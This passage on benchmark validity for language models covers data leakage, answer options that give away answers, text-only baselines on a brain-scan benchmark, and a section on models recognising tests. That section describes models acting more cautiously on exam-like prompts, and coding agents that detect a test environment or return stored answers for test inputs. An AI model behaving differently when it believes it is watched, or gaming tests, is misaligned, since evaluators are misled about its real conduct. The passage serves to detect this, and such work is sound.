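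When a model's training data are not public, an evaluator can stratify questions by publication date instead. If the model does much better on questions published before its training ended than on later ones, leakage is a likely cause, provided the two sets are closely matched in difficulty. Rewording old questions is a weaker check, since memorised answers may still carry over to the new wording.

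Answer options can reveal the correct answer even without data leakage. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used 400 Ukrainian legal questions that had passed a filter meant to catch this problem. Given the four options without the question, GPT-5.6 was right 52.4% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 34.3% and Nova Pro 25.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Rewording the instructions and relabelling the options made little difference. The filter was based on one model and left clues that another model could use.

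The ratio of accuracy without the question to accuracy with it was about 0.55 for GPT-5.6 and 0.46 for Sonnet 4.6. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from each accuracy, as Ye and colleagues do for missing images, lowers the ratios to about 0.39 and 0.19. As with missing images, these ratios don't show how often a model relies on the clues when it can also read the question.

Multimodal benchmarks have the same flaw when models can answer without the image, and the flaw is hard to remove. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, balances the "yes" and "no" answers, spreads the right answers evenly over the answer positions and removes dataset names from the questions. A text-only baseline still scored 49.4%, ten points above chance. Clinicians who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 48.9%.

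### When the model recognises a test

Language models can respond to cues that a prompt is a test. If a model is more careful or more cautious about harmful requests when a prompt looks like an exam, its results will not carry over to ordinary use, even if the questions and grading are sound.

In coding tasks, an evaluator can sometimes inspect this behaviour in the code. A program can check whether it is running in a test environment, or return stored answers for the test inputs. The agents in *TESTJACK* look for both, but the published totals combine them with other faults, so they give no rate for this behaviour.

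A model may correctly answer that a prompt comes from a benchmark and still treat it like any other prompt, just as it may encode a variable without using it. To find out whether the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, an evaluator can write the same request as an exam question and as an ordinary message, keep the facts and the correct response fixed, and compare repeated samples of the model's responses to each.

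A difference in results between exam-like and everyday versions would not prove that the model recognizes when it is being tested. Removing a few solved examples changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on contract clauses by 39 points, and nothing in that experiment suggests that the model was distinguishing tests from real work. The evaluator therefore needs several exam-like layouts and several everyday ones. If results vary as much within each group as between them, format is the simpler explanation. If every exam-like version produces more careful answers than any everyday one, it becomes more plausible that the model recognizes tests, and the benchmark score is a poor guide to how it behaves outside them.
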